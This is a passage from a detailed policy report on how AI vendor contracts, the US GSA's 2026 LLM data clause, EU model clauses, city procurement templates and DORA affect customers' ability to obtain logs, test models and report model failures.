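A non-disparagement clause can forbid criticism even when it is true and reveals no secrets. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, once told customers that they "will not publish reviews of this product without prior consent" and required approval to disclose benchmark results. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court found the language deceptive and barred the company from using it.

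Congress later passed the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individuals from posting honest reviews. The act protects individuals, so it probably wouldn't help an insurance company that signed a business agreement.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement and Anthropic's school terms have no non-disparagement clause. But OpenAI's agreement has a publicity clause that bars either side from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. The clause covers praise as well as criticism and is presumably meant mainly to control marketing, but it arguably also covers an insurer's press release about the failures of "our OpenAI claims assistant." The insurer could leave out OpenAI's name, but then other insurers wouldn't know whether the warning applied to them. Anthropic's school terms don't restrict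 customers' statements in this way, and Google's public-sector agreement expressly lets customers say that they use Google.

Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, which are usually private. Nobody outside can tell how many of them contain a non-disparagement clause.

### Arbitration and settlement

If the insurer sues over a bad answer, the complaint and evidence normally go into a public court file. But OpenAI and Anthropic send most disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case and there is no public file. According to ConductAtlas, the OpenAI agreement dated January 1, 2026, and in force that August, still requires this.

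Neither OpenAI's 2025 agreement nor Anthropic's school terms require the parties to keep a dispute confidential. Under the rules of JAMS, the arbitration company named in Anthropic's terms, JAMS and the arbitrator must keep the case confidential, but the parties can talk about it unless they agree otherwise or the arbitrator restricts them. A case can also become public if one side asks a court to enforce or overturn the result.

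Both companies rule out class actions, so customers with the same complaint can't combine their evidence in one lawsuit. OpenAI's 2025 terms do group arbitration cases into batches when at least 25 customers represented by the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within ninety days. One arbitrator could therefore hear all fifty insurers' cases together and see a rise in failures that no insurer could detect alone, but an insurer outside the batch couldn't read the case file.

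Most disputes settle, and settlements often include a confidentiality clause, which may bar the customer from describing a failure it was previously free to disclose. Some states limit these clauses. Florida, for example, voids agreements that conceal a "public hazard", but there is no general federal equivalent.

The table lists the terms most likely to affect a failure report.

| Vendor and document | Benchmarks | Other limits on reporting |
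|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business agreement, 2025 | No restriction | No public statement about the relationship; no bypassing of safeguards |
| Anthropic, school terms, 2026 | No restriction | No reverse engineering |
| AWS, service terms, 2026 | Allowed, with replication details and a right to test the customer in return | Observations about beta services are confidential |
| Google Cloud, service and preview terms, 2026 | Allowed on the same conditions, but not through a third party | No disclosure of output from some preview products |
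| Microsoft, API terms, 2021, and online services policy, 2024 | 2021 terms barred performance testing without permission | 2024 policy bars data extraction and evading restrictions in metaprompts |

### How American hospitals lost and regained the right to report

Restrictive contract terms became normal across the electronic health records industry. In 2005 Ross Koppel, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues described 22 ways that one hospital's electronic ordering system made medication errors more likely. In 2009 Koppel and David Kreda examined vendors' contracts in *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause*, a commentary in the medical journal JAMA.

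Koppel and Kreda objected to two kinds of clause. Under a hold-harmless clause, a hospital agreed not to make the vendor pay if the software contributed to a patient's injury. Vendors justified this by calling doctors and nurses "learned intermediaries", trained people who ought to catch the software's mistakes. The clause could apply even if the vendor already knew about the defect. Confidentiality clauses kept the hospital from warning other hospitals that used the same program. Together, the clauses gave the vendor less financial reason to fix the defect and meant that each hospital had to discover it separately.

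The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, examined the problem in *Health IT and Patient Safety* (2011). Its committee could not establish how much harm health software was causing, and gave secrecy clauses in contracts as one reason. It advised the health secretary to ensure that vendors let users share their experiences freely, including screenshots where safety was at stake.

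Vendors first responded with a code of conduct, which their trade association published in 2013. Companies that adopted it promised not to use contracts to stop customers from discussing patient safety. In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts between health systems and six large vendors through public-records requests. All but one still contained a clause that could keep large amounts of information from the public.

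Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act in December 2016. The government already certified health-record software, and hospitals and doctors needed certified products to do well under Medicare's payment programmes. The act required developers, as a condition of certification, not to "prohibit or restrict communication" about six subjects: the product's usability, its interoperability (how well it exchanges data with other systems), its security, users' experiences with it, how people have used it, and the developer's business practices in exchanging health data. The federal health IT office issued the detailed rule in 2020 but delayed compliance until April 2021 because of the pandemic.

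The rule most strongly protects reports to people who can act on them. Users may send "any information whatsoever" about an adverse event or unsafe condition, including trade secrets, to a government agency, an accreditation body or a patient safety organisation. They may also report cybersecurity incidents and unlawful practices to agencies without restriction, and make any disclosure that the law requires. Of these disclosures, OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard confidentiality terms clearly allow only those required by law.

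The rule also protects communications to anyone else, such as another hospital or a newspaper, but the developer may impose limited restrictions on them. It may silence its own employees and contractors. It may keep users from disclosing parts of the product that users don't see, such as source code, and it may protect its intellectual property as long as the restriction is no broader than necessary and allows fair use. Separate provisions cover screenshots and testing before release. Developers could no longer enforce old clauses that broke the rule, and they had to notify affected customers every year until they amended the contracts.

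A developer that breaks the rule can lose its certification, and with it much of its market. Few such cases are known, and no developer appears to have lost certification over a gag clause in the rule's first years. This could mean that vendors obey the rule or that customers don't complain. The health department announced an enforcement drive in September 2025, but it concerned information blocking, in which companies or hospitals obstruct the exchange of patients' data. In December 2025 the health IT office proposed to remove more than half of its technical certification criteria. The office can simplify the rule's details this way, but only Congress can repeal the ban on gag clauses, because it is in the statute.

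The rule applies only to developers of certified health software. It does not cover a company that sells a general-purpose model to an insurer, or one whose only product is an uncertified AI tool for hospitals.

### The vendors' case for restrictions

Vendors have reasonable grounds for some control over what customers report. A careless or hostile tester can make a good product look bad, for example by choosing poor settings or picking only the questions that a model gets wrong. That risk is a better reason to require testers to show their work than to silence them. AWS and Google already require this, but they ask for more than an insurer with confidential evidence can give. Under the Cures Act rule, developers can't ban communications just because they consider them unfair, but they can prohibit changes to screenshots other than annotating or resizing them. A vendor can also still sue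 over a false and damaging statement.

Security is a stronger reason for restriction, because a public description of an unfixed flaw can help attackers. The Cures Act rule addresses this only in part. It always lets users report a threat to a government agency, and it lets developers keep technical details that users don't see out of public reports, but it doesn't give developers time to fix a flaw before users publish it. The same rule would work poorly for language models, because an attack on a model is often just text that anyone can type, and developers couldn't keep that text out of public reports. A short delay before publication, with no delay for reports to regulators, would work better than a general ban.

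Health-record vendors also worried that competitors would copy their screen designs. The rule therefore lets them limit users to the number of screenshots needed to make the point, and it allows video only for problems that a still image can't show. AI companies have less reason to worry about this. A screenshot of a wrong answer about water damage shows only a question, a paragraph of text and a familiar chat window, and OpenAI's terms already assign ownership of the text to the customer.

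Secrecy is easiest to defend before release, when a product is unfinished and its testers have agreed to help improve it. The Cures Act rule lets developers restrict people from disclosing what they learn solely through such testing, but that permission largely ends once the product goes on sale. AWS's beta clause sets no such end date, so a customer that found a serious fault during the preview could still be barred from disclosing it after other customers had started paying for the finished service.

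## The US federal contract clause on government data in language models

Unlike the insurer in the invented example, which accepted OpenAI's terms as they stood, a federal agency can often make the vendor accept the government's terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts that other federal agencies use, has written a clause for this purpose, GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause gives the government ownership of most records of what a language model did for an agency, restricts what the vendor may do with those records, and requires the vendor to report some kinds of failure.

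GSA put the clause into effect on October 19, 2026, as a class deviation, which is an approved departure from the agency's published regulation for a whole class of contracts. A deviation serves as policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers, who manage contracts for the government, could use the clause as soon as GSA released it in late September. They can also add it to existing contracts.

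### Which contracts the clause covers

The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a large language model (LLM) is a material feature and the model handles government data. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), lists chatbots, agents and LLM-enabled document tools among covered products. The clause generally doesn't apply if a contractor uses an LLM only inside its own business, such as when a consultancy's staff use a chatbot to draft a report.

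The clause follows memorandum M-25-22, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum requires agencies to bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic agency data without explicit consent. It exempts common commercial products that happen to include AI. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* discusses the exemption's two-part test, which considers whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. GSA's June draft had a similar exemption, with word processors and map navigation as examples, but the final text expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. A word processor with a prominent AI assistant could therefore fall under the clause.

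The clause prevails over a vendor's own terms where they conflict, even if an employee has clicked "I agree" on the vendor's website. This could affect several of the commercial terms described earlier. For instance, Google's ban on letting third parties run benchmarks couldn't stop an agency from using testing rights that the clause gives it. An agency could also argue that the clause limits Anthropic's right to retain and review prompts sent to its most capable models, though Anthropic could decline to sell on those terms.

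A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and the company that signs with the government often resells or builds on someone else's model. GSA therefore uses a flow-down, a duty that the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. The June draft applied to developers and service providers with no direct government contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The draft sorted them into four roles, each with its own companion clause.

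Sellers objected that they couldn't make a large developer accept such duties. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors, asked for a safe harbour for contractors whose model supplier refuses to change its standard terms or disclose information. An executive at the chipmaker Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Rather than add a safe harbour, GSA dropped the four roles and limited the flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data. It also changed the main contractor's duty to vet those subcontractors to a "best efforts" standard.

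This change may leave a gap when an agency uses a model through a cloud platform that does not share prompts with the developer. The developer never handles the agency's data, so it apparently has no duties under the clause, even though it may be the first to know that an update has made the model worse.

### Three versions of the line between government and vendor data

GSA released its first draft in March 2026, a second in June and the final text in September. All three define government data as data inputs (whatever the government submits to the model) and data outputs (whatever the model produces under the contract). The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), counted logs, metadata, anonymised data and derivative data as outputs, so a vendor couldn't make a log its own by removing the names from it.

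The March draft made one exception, for "technical system-level data that contains no government data or government usage context". Its examples were performance metrics, processing times and token counts (tokens are the fragments of text that models process). Vendors need this information to bill customers and detect outages. But the draft didn't define "government usage context", and any number from an agency's account relates in some way to the agency's use of the system.

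GSA's June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), opened a second round of comments. The revised draft left the phrase undefined but recognised "background data", meaning the contractor's existing content, such as a reference library that the model searches. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked GSA to let contractors keep telemetry, security logs and usage metrics that contain no government data. The law firm Alston & Bird reported similar calls at GSA's July listening session to exclude metadata and logs.

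In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, worried that the same exception could also give vendors too much. She argued that a vendor can learn a lot about an agency without reading anything its employees typed. A sudden rise in activity, or a task that staff keep abandoning, may reveal the agency's priorities or weaknesses. A vendor that promises not to train on customers' data can still learn from these patterns. The vendor also sorts the records first, inside its own systems, and the June draft didn't require it to document how. By the time the government asked, the vendor might have reused or deleted the records.

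GSA's final definition closely resembles a three-part test that Tillipman proposed. A record has Government Usage Context if it exists because the government used the model under the contract, and if it also shows how agencies operate or would let someone reasonably draw "a material inference" about work they haven't made public, including its volume, aims and methods. The test applies to records both individually and together.

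Suppose a federal agency that pays flood claims uses an AI assistant. The time the assistant took to answer one question reveals almost nothing, so the vendor can probably keep that number. Hourly counts of questions about one county might reveal that the agency is preparing for many claims there, so the government probably owns those counts.

Failure records are harder to classify. A record that the assistant gave 3 wrong answers in 40,000 last month is mainly about the assistant. A record that the assistant misreads the rules on basements, and that staff overrule it, also shows how the agency decides claims. The second record would be much more useful to a developer fixing the assistant, but it is also more likely to belong to the government.

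The definition does not settle Tillipman's earlier questions about how significant an inference must be and whether to judge a record by what it reveals about one agency or about the government as a whole. She welcomed the definition as a clearer line in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), but said there was "still a lot of work to do".

The table shows how the main provisions changed.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
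|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Contracts for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Technical data the vendor may keep | Data with no government data or usage context | Much the same, with "usage context" still undefined | Technical system-level information, with a test for usage context |
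| Contractor's own content | No separate protection for content used in answers | Contractor owns the original, but the government owns outputs derived from it | Outputs exclude the underlying content |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |

### One wrong answer under the final clause

Suppose an integrator built the flood agency's assistant on another company's model. The assistant wrongly tells an employee that a policy covers a water damage claim, and a colleague discovers the mistake two months later.

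The government owns the claimant's letter, the question, the answer and the log of the exchange. The integrator still owns the standing instructions it wrote for the assistant, because the final definition of outputs excludes underlying background data. This exclusion partly answers the objection in IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026) that an AI system's intermediate logs record a contractor's proprietary methods step by step. It may still be hard to separate the integrator's instructions from the agency's questions when a log contains both.

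#### Who may read the exchange

Under the March draft's "eyes off" rule, people at the vendor could read government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. The vendor had to log each access and let the government see the log. The June draft was more detailed. According to PilieroMazza, another law firm, its controls included encryption, audit logs that didn't display the data, and a ban on human review. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that integrators can't generally stop a model's supplier from reviewing content. As described earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve some right to review content to catch misuse.

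GSA appears to have kept the principle but relaxed the controls. The final clause lets cloud hosts and providers of support, security and maintenance access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) notes that where the system records which human reviewers had access, the contractor must also make that information available to the agency. An engineer could therefore probably read the failed exchange to repair the assistant, but not to look for interesting errors to study.

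#### Whether the developer may use it to fix the model

Both drafts let vendors use government data to perform the contract, provide support, and for other purposes the contracting officer approved in writing, but barred them from using it to improve models for other customers. The changes that Will reports in the final clause don't include lifting this ban, and M-25-22 separately calls for a ban on training without consent.

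The integrator may therefore use the failed exchange to correct the assistant's instructions or the search that found the wrong page of the policy. The developer may not add the exchange to the training data for its next commercial model without permission. The ban also covers an artificial version of the exchange generated by the assistant, because the drafts' definition of outputs includes synthetic data.

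The developer's right to use a general lesson is less clear. An engineer repairing the assistant might notice that the model often ignores exclusions listed in an appendix. The engineer could then write a test for this fault, using no government text, and run it on the model sold to everyone. Tillipman found no rule in the June draft for deciding when applying such a lesson stops being a use of government data.

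She suggested adapting the federal rules on conflicts of interest among contractors. If the same people or systems had access to government data and worked on the commercial product, the government could infer a prohibited use. The vendor could rebut the inference with dated product plans or evidence that separate teams did the work. This would let developers act on general lessons, but they would have to keep much better records of how they find and fix faults.

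The agency might also be able to help the developer by sending feedback. The March draft gave the government ownership of its feedback, but the ban on the vendor using that feedback to improve the system applied only if it contained government data and confidential information. So an employee could apparently have written a fictional claim that produced the same error and sent it to the vendor.

#### Who must learn of the failure, and when

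The final clause requires the contractor to notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that degrades the model's performance or truthfulness, increases bias or weakens safeguards. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects. Neither of the clause's two notice duties requires anyone to report a single wrong answer. The contractor may have to report an update that caused the assistant to misread this kind of policy, but it has nothing to report if the assistant has always misread such policies, because nothing has changed.

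The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may get no advance warning, as Zava points out. A contractor that doesn't look for changes may never have to report one. In the Claude Code case described earlier, Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause of one bug after users began to complain. If the assistant had a similar problem, the seven days might not begin until the contractor finished investigating, although the agency could argue that they began once the contractor knew performance had fallen.

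The contractor must also notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. The wrong answer would not normally be a violation, but training a commercial model on the exchange probably would be, if the developer did so. The contractor has less time to report this misuse than to report an update that caused the wrong answer.

The drafts had a separate rule for security incidents. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes the June version, which required notice within 72 hours and then daily updates. The March version required the contractor to preserve relevant logs for at least 90 days. The contractor might have had to report the wrong answer under this rule if a prompt injection in a claimant's document had caused it, but would not have had to if the model had simply misread the document.

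### What the agency can find out for itself

The government may run its own automated tests on the assistant as its employees actually use it, and the contractor must use its best efforts to provide the tools. The flood agency could turn a year of known mistakes into a test and run it again after each update. Unlike an insurer that wants to publish a benchmark of Amazon's services, the agency doesn't have to reveal its test cases. The March draft classified the government's tests as government data, so the contractor couldn't demand to see them and couldn't use them to improve its commercial models.

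The agency may also get time to compare an old model with its replacement. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer both at once for at least 30 days before a major version change and 15 days before a minor one. If the developer decides to retire a model, an integrator must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and do its best to obtain access to the replacement.

For systems that take several steps, the contractor must provide a summary of recorded actions, the models used and the sources consulted. The March draft required more, including the reasons for choosing each model and relevant excerpts from sources. The final version covers only functions that the system performs and records, and the clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The flood agency might learn from the summary that the assistant consulted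 an outdated policy, but the summary would help much less if the assistant had misread the right one.

The agency could then ask the developer for documents. The March draft entitled the government to existing documentation on a system's logic, known limitations and performance metrics. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the June version let contractors withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets. This exemption probably survived, because Will's account of the final changes doesn't mention its removal and many of those changes also favour contractors. A vendor might then try to withhold its own failure rates as trade secrets. It would have a weaker argument for withholding the agency's logs, because the government owns them.

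The agency should copy what it needs before the contract ends. The contractor must then permanently delete government data, including backups, and any model versions fine-tuned for the government, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. The contractor must also document the deletion. Deletion protects the agency's secrets, but it could destroy the evidence of a mistake discovered later.

### Objections to the clause

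Technology companies objected to much more than the telemetry rules. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the critics of the June draft, who complained about its limits on open-source AI and its "unbiased AI principles". Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule entirely. GSA received more than 75 comments that summer and removed the list of principles, though contractors must still provide related documents on request.

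The government's tests may still look for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported testing for bias but said she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant. The phrase also creates a problem for performance data, because officials can check an answer about flood coverage against the policy but may disagree about whether an answer is ideological. Because the government can suspend a system at any time, a vendor may feel pressure to satisfy the official in charge.

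GSA accepted several requests to narrow the clause but apparently not every request to make it less demanding. ACT, which represents app developers, wanted the scope to depend on the amount and sensitivity of the data (*Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology*, 2026), but the final scope depends mainly on what the government is buying. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), another contractors' association, wanted GSA to phase in the requirements, but GSA made the clause mandatory for new contracts three weeks after releasing it.

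Tillipman accepts that the government may choose stricter terms than commercial buyers get, but warns that these terms will have drawbacks. Vendors may need separate systems and new commitments from their suppliers, and some may decide not to sell to the government. These drawbacks are reasonable to accept for records that reveal what an agency is investigating or planning, but harder to justify for records of a routine error that the agency would like the developer to fix.

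### How much the developer can no longer see

Suppose ten of the fifty organisations in the earlier example are federal agencies and the other forty are private insurers. The developer can study failures that the insurers report, but not those in the agencies' records. The insurers' combined failures rise from 80 a month before the update to 120 a month after it, an increase of (120 − 80) / √80, or about 4.5 standard deviations. With all fifty organisations the increase was 5 standard deviations, so the developer has lost little of its ability to detect the fault.

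Now suppose the update affects only the model's reading of federal flood rules, which the private insurers don't use. The insurers' failures stay at 80, and the developer sees nothing unusual. The ten agencies' combined failures rise from 20 to 30, an increase of about 2.2 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a month that bad about twice in a hundred months. Each agency sees only its own rise from 2 to 3, which is too small to notice.

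The restrictions therefore do the most harm when a fault is specific to government work, and the agencies bear most of that harm. Ordinary commercial terms can also restrict vendors, so the federal clause takes away less than it first appears to. OpenAI's standard agreement, for example, already bars it from using business customers' content to improve its services without consent. The larger difference is that the federal clause also covers logs, metadata and patterns of use, which commercial vendors are often free to study.

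An agency can reduce the loss by requiring the integrator, in the contract, to detect and measure wrong answers. The integrator can then use government data to do so, because it is performing the contract. The agency could also permit the developer in writing to use particular failures once sensitive details are removed. Neither step requires changing the clause, but someone at the agency has to ask for it.

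### Sharing findings with other agencies and the public

The ten agencies could detect the fault if they combined their records, and the clause doesn't appear to prevent this. In the March draft, "the Government" meant every entity entitled to buy through GSA, not just the agency that placed the order, and this wider government owned the logs and the tests. The draft also required the government to keep contractors' confidential documents secret, but an agency could argue that showing them to another agency was not a disclosure outside the government. Privacy law and security rules may still restrict what agencies can exchange.

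Sharing between agencies is optional, however. The contractor notifies the government under a particular contract, and neither Will nor Zava reports any duty to forward those notices to other agencies. M-25-22 required GSA to create an online repository where executive-branch agencies could share information about buying AI. Agencies could use it to exchange test results as well as contract language, but the memorandum doesn't establish a system for counting failures across the government.

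The clause does not itself give the public, researchers or other buyers access to the data. Someone could file a freedom-of-information request for an agency's records, but the agency may withhold trade secrets and other exempt material. The forty private insurers gain no rights from the flood agency's contract. Zava recommends that private buyers ask for similar terms when they renew their contracts, but cautions them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

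## What cities, banks and other buyers obtain by negotiation

A federal agency can point to GSA's clause when a vendor objects to handing over records, but a city, a hospital or a private insurer has to ask for each right separately. If the insurer in the invented example negotiates this time when it renews its contract, its lawyers could ask for exported logs, audits, independent tests, notice of incidents at other customers, root-cause reports, help with regulators' enquiries, and records kept after the contract ends.

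Few signed contracts are public, so law firms' accounts are some of the only evidence of what private buyers obtain. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that sophisticated buyers are pushing for audit rights and performance-based warranties. Vendors resist some of these terms, but the firm sees them slowly conceding where AI performs critical tasks. It gives no figures, and firms that draft such contracts have some reason to present these terms as the coming norm.

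### Seven access rights and how vendors narrow them

An exported log contains the insurer's questions and the model's answers, ideally with the time, the model version and any documents the model used. The insurer can then match an answer to a claims file months later. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* lists audit logs and performance dashboards among the commitments found in contracts for AI agents. A log is more useful than a dashboard because the insurer can calculate its own totals from it, whereas a dashboard shows only the totals the vendor chose. Vendors can limit this access by leaving fields out of the export, such as safety filter results, or by deleting records early, so the contract has to specify both the fields and the retention period.

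An audit can cover records that the insurer never had, such as the vendor's test results, complaint files and procedures for approving updates. But many audit clauses aren't designed to check how well the system performs. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026), a guide for customers, recommends audit rights over "security and data processing practices". That wording doesn't cover wrong answers, and neither does the audit clause in OpenAI's standard terms. Vendors can also limit audits to one a year, charge for their staff's time, or offer an outside auditor's certificate instead.

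Independent testing shows how the system performs on the insurer's own cases. National Law Review recommends pilots before launch and a right to run red-team tests, where testers try to make the system fail. Morgan Lewis describes "shadow-mode" operation, in which the AI works on real cases but its answers don't affect decisions. But a short pilot will usually miss rare failures. If 1 answer in 20,000 is badly wrong, a pilot of 1,000 questions has only about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99995¹⁰⁰⁰) of catching one. For a 95% chance, the insurer would need about 60,000 questions, which is a month and a half of its normal traffic, and someone would have to check every answer.

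The insurer therefore also needs a right to test after launch. A vendor can restrict this by requiring permission for each test or by barring outside testers, as Google does for benchmarks. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract management for AI technology*, a guide for public buyers, warns that a customer's technology staff sometimes interrupt the service by accident when their search for vulnerabilities sets off the vendor's security alerts.

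Notice of incidents at other customers would probably help the insurer most, because its own 2 or 3 failures a month are too few to reveal a bad update. National Law Review recommends that vendors disclose safety incidents and model updates. But a vendor might define incidents as only security breaches or outages, or refuse to describe other customers' problems because it owes those customers confidentiality.

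A numerical trigger would avoid both difficulties. Suppose the vendor normally receives 50 reports of bad answers a month from the fifty insurers together. It could promise to warn all of them when a month's total passes 71, three standard deviations above normal (50 + 3 × √50), and to name only the model version and type of task. If the insurers report half their failures, the update in the example would raise the total to 75 and trigger the warning without identifying any insurer.

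A root-cause report explains which change caused a failure, which versions it affected and how the vendor fixed it. Software vendors commonly write such reports after outages, but a model can give wrong answers without an outage. Morgan Lewis points out that an AI system can be "available" under an ordinary service agreement while its outputs are harmful or biased. The contract therefore has to require a report when wrong answers increase. Even then, the vendor may supply only a short summary or mark the report confidential. An integrator may not know the cause, because the developer hasn't told it what changed.

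If a regulator asks why an insurer refused a group of claims, the insurer may need its AI vendor's documents and engineers to answer. National Law Review recommends having the vendor promise to cooperate with regulatory enquiries and keep the logs needed for compliance. A vendor might agree to help only at the insurer's expense, or only after a formal legal demand. The second condition would leave the insurer without help if it wanted to approach the regulator voluntarily.

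The last right concerns records when the contract ends. National Law Review advises customers to require the vendor to return or permanently delete their data. Return is safer because deletion can destroy evidence, as it can under the GSA clause. But a vendor may count only prompts and answers as the customer's data and withhold its metadata and incident files. The insurer should name those records in the contract and request them before the vendor's deletion period ends (30 days under OpenAI's standard terms).

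### The EU's model clauses

Public bodies in the EU can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a template schedule that a buyer attaches to its main contract. The clauses are for systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who receives public benefits. Using them is voluntary, and the Commission calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position.

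The vendor must design the system to record events automatically, keep the logs under its control throughout the contract, and hand them over at the end. This prevents logs from disappearing after 30 days. Real-time access to the logs is an optional clause. A buyer that leaves it out could still demand logs during the contract as evidence that the vendor is complying, but might have to argue about which ones it needs.

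The audit clause goes much further than OpenAI's. The buyer may audit the vendor once a year or after a substantial modification of the system, and the audit may include staff interviews and visits to the vendor's premises. The buyer pays for any outside auditor. It also pays the vendor a reasonable fee, unless the audit finds that the vendor has broken its obligations. The buyer may publish the audit's conclusions, so other public bodies could learn of a fault.

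The clauses require the vendor to update its assessment of the system's risks, partly with data from post-market monitoring (tracking a product's failures after sale), and to give the buyer each new version without delay. A serious fault at another customer should eventually appear in the assessment, although the clauses don't require the vendor to warn one customer about incidents at another.

The buyer has to set its own performance requirements, because the annex on accuracy contains only the instruction "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." The procurement-law scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, considers the lack of substantive requirements the clauses' biggest shortcoming. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, he noted that the lighter 2023 version, for less risky systems, had no audit terms by default.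 A buyer that started from that version might never learn that it could have asked for an audit.

### What happens when US cities ask

American local governments wrote their own texts because vendors were reluctant to answer questions. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, vendors hesitated to tell the city's privacy staff how their products used data, and other governments had the same experience. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 and started what became the GovAI Coalition. It now has more than 600 public-sector members, according to Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*

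The GovAI Coalition's fact sheet has 23 open-ended questions for vendors, including how they trained the system and how well it performs. An early version, *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, stated that vendors' answers would go into a registry and might become public. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) report in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* that the coalition's vendor agreement, a contract addendum, requires vendors to prepare an incident response plan, remedy incidents and give the government a means to monitor and audit performance. The fact sheet mostly provides what the vendor knew before the sale, so a city needs the agreement to learn how the system performs in its own use.

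Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed fact sheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies. Twenty-one of the fact sheets contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Other vendors gave a number that nobody could check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. One vendor answered the question about performance by stating how much time its product saved.

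Vendors said they feared helping their competitors. Several expected that anything they wrote to a government could be released under a freedom-of-information request. Others had built their products on another company's model and couldn't describe training data they had never seen. Some of the reluctance therefore comes from publication, so a city might learn more by asking the same questions privately. One agency employee said a vendor had answered imperfectly but in good faith because it trusted the agency not to use the answers against it.

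Johnson and colleagues earlier interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They found that many AI purchases never reach a stage where the city could negotiate. Employees can often buy cheap software with a government purchasing card, and free trials and donated products may involve no payment. Some cities adopt a contract that another government has already signed, often without renegotiating its terms. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already uses. In these cases the city usually has either the vendor's standard terms or terms that another government negotiated, and the GovAI agreement has no effect.

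Cities that asked for performance data often didn't get it. Three of the 19 employees said vendors had refused to break down accuracy by demographic group, and three said vendors wouldn't hand over data collected on the city's own staff or residents. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot-detection system still worked, but the vendor provided neither evaluations nor advice on doing them, so employees devised their own measures. Four interviewees had evaluated systems themselves, while seven thought evaluation was the vendor's job. A privacy specialist whose department received a performance figure didn't know whether it was good.

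The two studies share several researchers, and neither sample is random. The researchers found the seven cities through personal contacts, and large cities were overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence of these problems and their causes, but not of what share of American cities have them. Smaller cities may well do worse, because their employees were less likely to know that the coalition's templates existed.

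The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that states require vendors to complete fact sheets to win or renew a contract. That would probably produce more completed forms, but a vendor could still answer "high accuracy" and satisfy the rule. The state would also need to specify the measure, the test cases and the period.

### Why a bank gets more than a city

EU law requires European banks' contracts with technology suppliers to include basic access rights, so the banks don't have to negotiate for them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms, and its Article 30 lists the required terms. The firm must be able to recover its data in an easily accessible format if the supplier fails or the contract ends. The supplier must help with incidents related to its service, either free or at a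 price set in advance, and must cooperate with the firm's regulators.

The requirements are stricter when the service supports a critical or important function, as an AI system that decides insurance claims might. The contract must then set precise performance targets, and the supplier must report developments that could materially affect its ability to meet them. The firm, its appointed auditor and its regulator must have unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. The detailed rules also allow joint audits, so European insurers that use the same vendor could send one team and share its findings.

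DORA mainly covers outages and cyberattacks, however. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems. A model that runs smoothly but misreads policies might never cause such an incident. The performance targets can include accuracy, but only if the bank writes it into the contract, just as a city has to fill in the EU's blank annex.

The bank's main advantage is that it cannot lawfully sign without these terms. The same law binds every bank in the EU, so a vendor can't avoid the terms by selling to another EU bank. A city that insists on the GovAI agreement has no such legal backing, and the vendor can sell to another city on its own terms. The bank's regulator can also use the access rights itself and penalise a bank that failed to obtain them. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named the first technology suppliers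 they would oversee directly, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

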